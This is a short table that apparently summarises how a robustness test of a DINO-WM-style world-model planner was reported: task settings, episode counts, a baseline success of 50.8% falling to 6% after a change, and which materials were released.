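| Task | Trajectory source, goal offset, step budget, success rule | Random policy, 25, 50, the rule used for DINO-WM |
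| Change | Exact values, and whether the goal image shows them | Not stated |
| Episodes | Number in each condition, and whether they are the same ones | Probably 50 changed and 250 or 256 unchanged; pairing not stated |
| Control | Success with nothing changed, and with a sham change | 50.8%; no sham change |
| Result | Success after the change | 6% |
| Floor and ceiling | Random actions, doing nothing, and an oracle, in both conditions | Not stated |
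| Loss | Points lost, with an interval | 44.8 points; roughly 33 to 52 if the counts are 50 and 256 |
| Other tests | Every factor and planner tested, including those with no effect | Thirteen factors, three planners |
| Files | Weights, code, episode list, outcome of each episode | Code and configurations released; episode list not stated |
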